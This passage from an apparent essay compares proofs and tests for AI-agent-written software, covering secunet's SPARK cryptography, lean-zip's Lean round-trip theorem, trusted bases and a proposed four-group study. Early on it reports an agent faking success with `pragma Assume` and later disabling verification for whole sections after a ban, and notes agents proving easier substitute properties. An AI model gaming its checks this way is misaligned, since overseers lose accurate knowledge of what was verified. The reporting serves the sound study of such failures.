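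- Required: hash(K, H, X, session identifier)
- Written: hash(K, X, H, session identifier)

The opening exchange still succeeded because it depends on H but not the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys, and the test would have passed.

The third failure came while the agent was working on ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme. It couldn't prove some obligations, so it marked them with `pragma Assume`, SPARK's equivalent of Dafny's `assume`, and reported success. Philipp noticed, and the skill file now forbids this. The agent later got much the same effect by turning off verification for whole sections of code. A blanket ban on turning it off wouldn't work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside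 the proof. Philipp therefore relies on the written rule and his own review. A list of approved exceptions that the agent can't edit would be safer.

### Why both results can be right

Luu's agents chose which statements to prove and could finish without proving anything about their Rust code. At secunet, GNATprove examined the code itself, and a module wasn't finished until its proof obligations passed. GNATprove also generates many of these obligations from the code, such as one for each array access that could go out of bounds, and an agent can't satisfy them by proving an easy fact about something else.

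Agents commonly seem to switch to an easier proof. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz asked Claude Code to write a Java method and check it with a verifier. Without special instructions, the agent wrote a separate Dafny program and reasoned about that instead, and the user had to ask it to check the Java code. The researchers then supplied skills that help agents choose and run more than 60 verifiers, but they report only a handful of examples and no measurement of code quality.

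When a person picks the right property, a model can do useful proof work on Zstd itself. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a small Zstd decoder in Lean. Part of the format works like a machine with numbered states. Each state i stands for a symbol, and the decoder finds the next state by reading some number of bits, b_i, and adding them to a base number, B_i. Decoding works only if, for every symbol in use and every possible next state x, exactly one of that symbol's states satisfies

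B_i ≤ x < B_i + 2^(b_i)

In the post's example there are 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and the symbol B has five of them. These five lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, so together they reach every state exactly once. The Zstd standard supplies three sample tables to test against, but the theorem covers every table the program can build. Several models proved it, along with three related properties, in about 20 minutes using a small part of a $20 monthly subscription. They first had to rewrite the table-building code in a style that is easier to reason about. The decoder is about ten times slower than the ordinary Zstd program.

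The two projects also measured different things. Luu counted programs that passed hidden tests and had a comparison group without instructions. Philipp counted proved obligations and had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many defects the same agents would have left under the same supervision without a prover. Some of GNATprove's proofs would also be worth less in Rust, whose ordinary compiler and run-time checks already prevent most invalid memory access, though sometimes by stopping the program with an error.

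The results suggest that mentioning proof in a prompt barely helps, but that a prover the agent can't bypass removes whole classes of error. They don't show whether an equally strict requirement for tests would do as well.

### A compression library with a proved round trip

The Lean version of zlib, now called lean-zip, is the result of a larger effort. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and that the proof has 32,000 lines. Work continued after that, and the slides of *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) list about 660 sessions with Claude Code and 653 accepted changes between February 19 and April 22.

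Its main theorem originally stated that for all data d smaller than 2^30 bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level ℓ,

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura traces the size limit to the "fuel" that the agent used in the proof. Fuel is a counter that sets a maximum number of steps, which makes it easy to show that a loop ends. The version that Lean presented in June replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size m, which the caller chooses:

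if size(d) ≤ m, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = d

So the awkward limit has become an ordinary setting. But a round trip would still succeed if the compressor and decompressor shared a mistake. If both failed to reverse the same piece of data, as some of Luu's agents did, every file would come back intact, but no other program could read the compressed version. That is why it matters that lean-zip also passes zlib's existing tests.

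The theorem also covers only data that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send other files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with such files. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software nearly 106 million times.

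*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the library's own Lean code but two problems around it. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. This code reads a file's size from the archive and tries to reserve that much memory, so a 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes crashes the program. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the stated size first.

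The other problem was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so they wrap around to zero at 2^64. If the size listed in a file is the largest possible, n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the runtime may write far more data than the 23 bytes it reserved can hold. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

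The round-trip theorem explains little of the impressive clean result for the library's own code, because it doesn't cover hostile files. Lean is memory-safe, so the library would have had much of its protection without the proof. The ordinary C library, zlib, lacks that protection. Its change list in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* includes a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. A fair test of what proof adds would therefore compare lean-zip with an unproved version in a memory-safe language, such as Rust.

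### What a proof takes for granted

Both problems in lean-zip were outside its proof. Every verified program depends on things its proof doesn't cover, which together make up its trusted base.

| What users have to trust | Example | Another way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Code outside the proof | lean-zip's archive reader; secunet's network connections | Fuzzing; tests against other programs |
| Compiler and runtime | The overflow in Lean's runtime; the GCC-based compiler at secunet | Tests of the compiled program; a proof about the machine code |
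| Timing | A routine that takes longer for some secret keys than for others | Timing tools |
| Hardware | A processor that leaks data between programs | Tests on the real machine, which catch only some leaks |
| The checker | The Lean flaws of summer 2026 | A second, independent kernel |

Code outside the proof usually sits behind a wrapper, a small module with a specification that the verifier accepts without checking the code inside. At secunet, wrappers handle network connections and get random numbers from the operating system. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program uses these wrappers correctly. If the random-number wrapper returned the same bytes every time, every proof would still pass, but the encryption would be insecure.

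A proof about the machine code, such as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's for xv6, removes the need to trust the compiler, but is hard to do casually. The programmer behind the Zstd decoder tried to prove that optimized assembly matches Lean functions, with language models doing most of the work, but succeeded only for tiny functions, according to ImperialViolet.

A proof that a program gives the right answer doesn't limit how long the answer takes, and that time can reveal a secret. Suppose a program checks a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It meets its specification because it accepts only the right code. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is correct, so an attacker can find the code one character at a time. For an eight-digit code, that takes at most 80 guesses instead of 100 million.

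Testing can catch some timing leaks, so de Moura overstates the case for proof by calling a leak of this kind invisible to testing. At secunet, the agents ran two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to check some of the encryption routines for timing leaks. A failed check sent the agent back to work, just like a failed proof. A proof could cover every input, but only if the specification limits timing. Philipp lists such a proof as future work.

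Tests run the compiled program, so they can expose faults in several of these layers at once. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* mentions a 2011 study of the verified C compiler CompCert, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified passes. So proofs tend to hold up where people have applied them, and testing is good at finding bugs in the remaining code.

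Cedar, Amazon's authorization software, deliberately combines proofs and tests. Amazon models Cedar's rules in Lean, but customers use a version written in Rust. One rule is that a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Every night, about 100 million randomly generated requests go to both versions, and according to Pant, Amazon doesn't release a version unless the two give the same answers. The tests can't cover every request, so a small gap remains between the Lean model and the Rust code. SWE-Proof, by Ma and colleagues, has the same kind of gap between the proved model program and the real patch. But this approach lets Amazon give customers the fast Rust version without having to prove anything about it.

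### A comparison at equal cost

To settle the question, researchers would have agents write the same programs under four conditions, with the same limits on tokens, computing time and human supervision in each.

| Group | What must succeed before the agent may stop |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing in particular |
| Tests | Unit tests, and property-based tests of the specification on many valid inputs |
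| Proof | A verifier's check of the real code against the same specification |
| Both | The tests and the proof, within the same total budget |

All groups should receive the same specification, so that the experiment measures what the proof adds. In SWE-Proof, a correct specification alone helped Claude Opus 4.8 resolve more issues, so a proof group might do better only because it alone had one. The test and proof groups would also need guidance of similar quality, written by people who know each method well. Otherwise the result might only reflect which skill file was better.

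*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) is a good model for the controls. It tested whether agents work differently when they can see how many tokens remain. The researchers gave the comparison group a neutral message in the same place and specified the main comparison in advance. The joke instruction in Luu's experiment served the same purpose as the neutral message, though he didn't plan it that way. The budget study also shows why a trial run is useful. In its pilot, agents solved 26 of 27 tasks, mostly in a single call, so those tasks would have left almost no room for any instruction to help.

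Proved obligations shouldn't count towards the result, because only one method produces them. The researchers would grade every program with hidden tests, interoperability tests against independent implementations, a fixed amount of fuzzing and a check for timing leaks. Some tasks should have a published standard, as Zstd and FrodoKEM do, and others should be ordinary features without one. Proofs might give better software than tests when there is a standard and worse software when there isn't.

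Supervision would take more effort than any other part of the study. Each group would need about 390 runs to detect a difference between 50% and 60% of programs passing. Philipp's first three modules took a little over five hours of supervision each, and at that rate one group would need about 2,000 hours. A realistic study would therefore use automatic gates and fixed written guidance for most runs, and human supervisors for a much smaller number. The supervised runs would show whether supervision helps one method more than the other only if the difference is large.

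A first version could take much less work by using Luu's Zstd task, which already has hidden tests and results for agents without instructions. Researchers could add the four properties of the decoding tables that ImperialViolet lists. One group of agents would have to prove that its Rust code satisfies these properties before finishing, and another would have to test them on thousands of generated tables. Agents often make mistakes in this part of the format, so the hidden tests would have a good chance of revealing an advantage for either method.
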